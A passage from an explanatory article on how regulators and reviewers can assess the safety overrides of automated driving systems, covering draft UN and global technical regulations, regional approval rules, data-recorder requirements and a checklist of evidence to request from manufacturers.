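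Reviewers still need road data to estimate risk from the test result. If a relevant fault coincides with a committed action once every 10 million km and the supervisor misses 1% of these cases, a missed override occurs about once every billion kilometres. Fault injection can measure the miss rate, but the frequency of faults can only come from records of real vehicles, which are scarce.

### What approval rules require

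UN Regulation No. 185, on automated driving systems, is still a draft. Under the United Nations notification, countries have until 30 January 2027 to object, and if too few do, the regulation takes effect on the date of its adoption. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, covers countries under a different agreement, including the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each of these countries is expected to begin its own process for adopting some or all of a global technical regulation, and must give the reason in writing if it decides it cannot.

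Both texts rely more on a manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and its monitoring of cars in use than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The law firm Sidley Austin found no objective, quantitative performance requirements in an early 2026 draft of the global text (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The draft requires the system to drive without causing a collision and to try to reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid. Uber's test software would have struggled to meet the second requirement because it was designed not to brake at full strength to reduce the severity of an unavoidable collision.

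The draft also expects the system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Consumer Reports (2026) objected that this comparison is insufficient without objective measurement criteria. Later proposed guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let manufacturers choose among several comparison methods, none of which is presumed better. A manufacturer will therefore have to propose its own limits for detection delay and false overrides, and the reviewer will have to decide whether those limits are strict enough.

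Under a June 2026 proposal to amend the global text, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers would describe how the system responds to failures, for example through a fallback, redundant or diverse components, or the removal of some driving functions. They would also document the limits of each simulation tool. In the new rules, the safe end state is called a *mitigated* risk condition. The rules specify when the car must reach this state but not how, according to proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). Under that guidance, the car should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on.

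Harm caused by the override itself can therefore go unreported. In an April 2026 paper (listed on GlobalAutoRegs), the engineering association SAE pointed out that the text does not require manufacturers to report a stop in an unsafe place, or conflicts with other traffic on the way to it, as long as the car reaches the required condition. A car that stopped just beyond a blind bend because of a false alarm could count as a success. Reviewers should ask manufacturers for these cases anyway.

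Other rules differ by region:

- **European Union:** European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) is already in force, in a version consolidated in March 2026. It governs the approval of fully automated vehicles before sale.
- **China:** A mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, will apply to new types of Level 3 and Level 4 vehicle from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. As summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, it requires the car to be able to change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre and to choose where to stop according to the severity of the failure.
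- **United States:** Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and there is no federal approval test for automated driving. NHTSA began collecting comments on new voluntary guidance on 31 July 2026 and plans to accept them for a year. Consumer Reports wants independent experts to check safety cases, because otherwise the manufacturer alone decides whether its system is safe enough.

### What the car should record

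A reviewer can check an override only if the car records enough to reconstruct it. The draft global text requires a data recorder for automated driving, with output in standard formats. An April 2026 correction, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, requires images from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after.

Fourteen seconds of images would cover the whole braking example, but they would not show when dirt began to build up on the lens ten minutes earlier. The car could keep the monitor's grades for much longer, because ten sensors with a one-byte grade each, recorded ten times a second, produce only 360 kilobytes an hour.

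The one-second clock accuracy that UN Regulation 157 requires is also not enough to check a budget of 1.4 seconds. All the components should share one clock accurate to about a hundredth of a second, so that investigators can put the first failed check, the alarm, the decision and the change in brake pressure in order. Those times would also answer most of the questions about delays that NHTSA put to Tesla in July 2026.

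Every override should trigger a recording, including one that ends without incident. If only crashes trigger recordings, the manufacturer will collect examples of overrides that failed and almost none of overrides that worked. Consumer Reports also asks for the distance driven with the system engaged, which is needed to calculate a crash rate.

### Evidence a reviewer should ask for

- Written definitions of a missed and a false override, including how the manufacturer counts late overrides and cases in which the sensor was faulty but the obstacle was real.
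- The detection delay for each type and severity of fault, with the slowest cases and the share of faults the monitor never detected.
- Results for faults that began during a manoeuvre, reported separately from those that began before it.
- Matching runs with and without the fault, with and without the override, and with the road empty and occupied.
- A time budget for each hazardous situation, with the slowest measured time for every stage and the assumed distance to the driver behind.
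- A list of conditions such as glare and fog that can defeat a working sensor, with the detection distance and the permitted speed in each.
- Evidence that the monitor and the supervisor still work when the suspect sensor, its power supply or its computer fails.
- The number of false overrides on the road, together with the kilometres, committed actions, weather and software version behind it.
- The source of the assumed fault rates, and the effect on the overall risk if they are ten times too low.
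- Every collision, near miss and unsafe stopping place that followed an override, even if the car reached its required end state.
- A comparison of simulated and real-vehicle results, including the cases in which they disagreed.
- Complete recordings of several overrides, chosen by the reviewer and not by the manufacturer.
- A rule for which tests the manufacturer must repeat after a change to the sensors, the monitor or the driving software.
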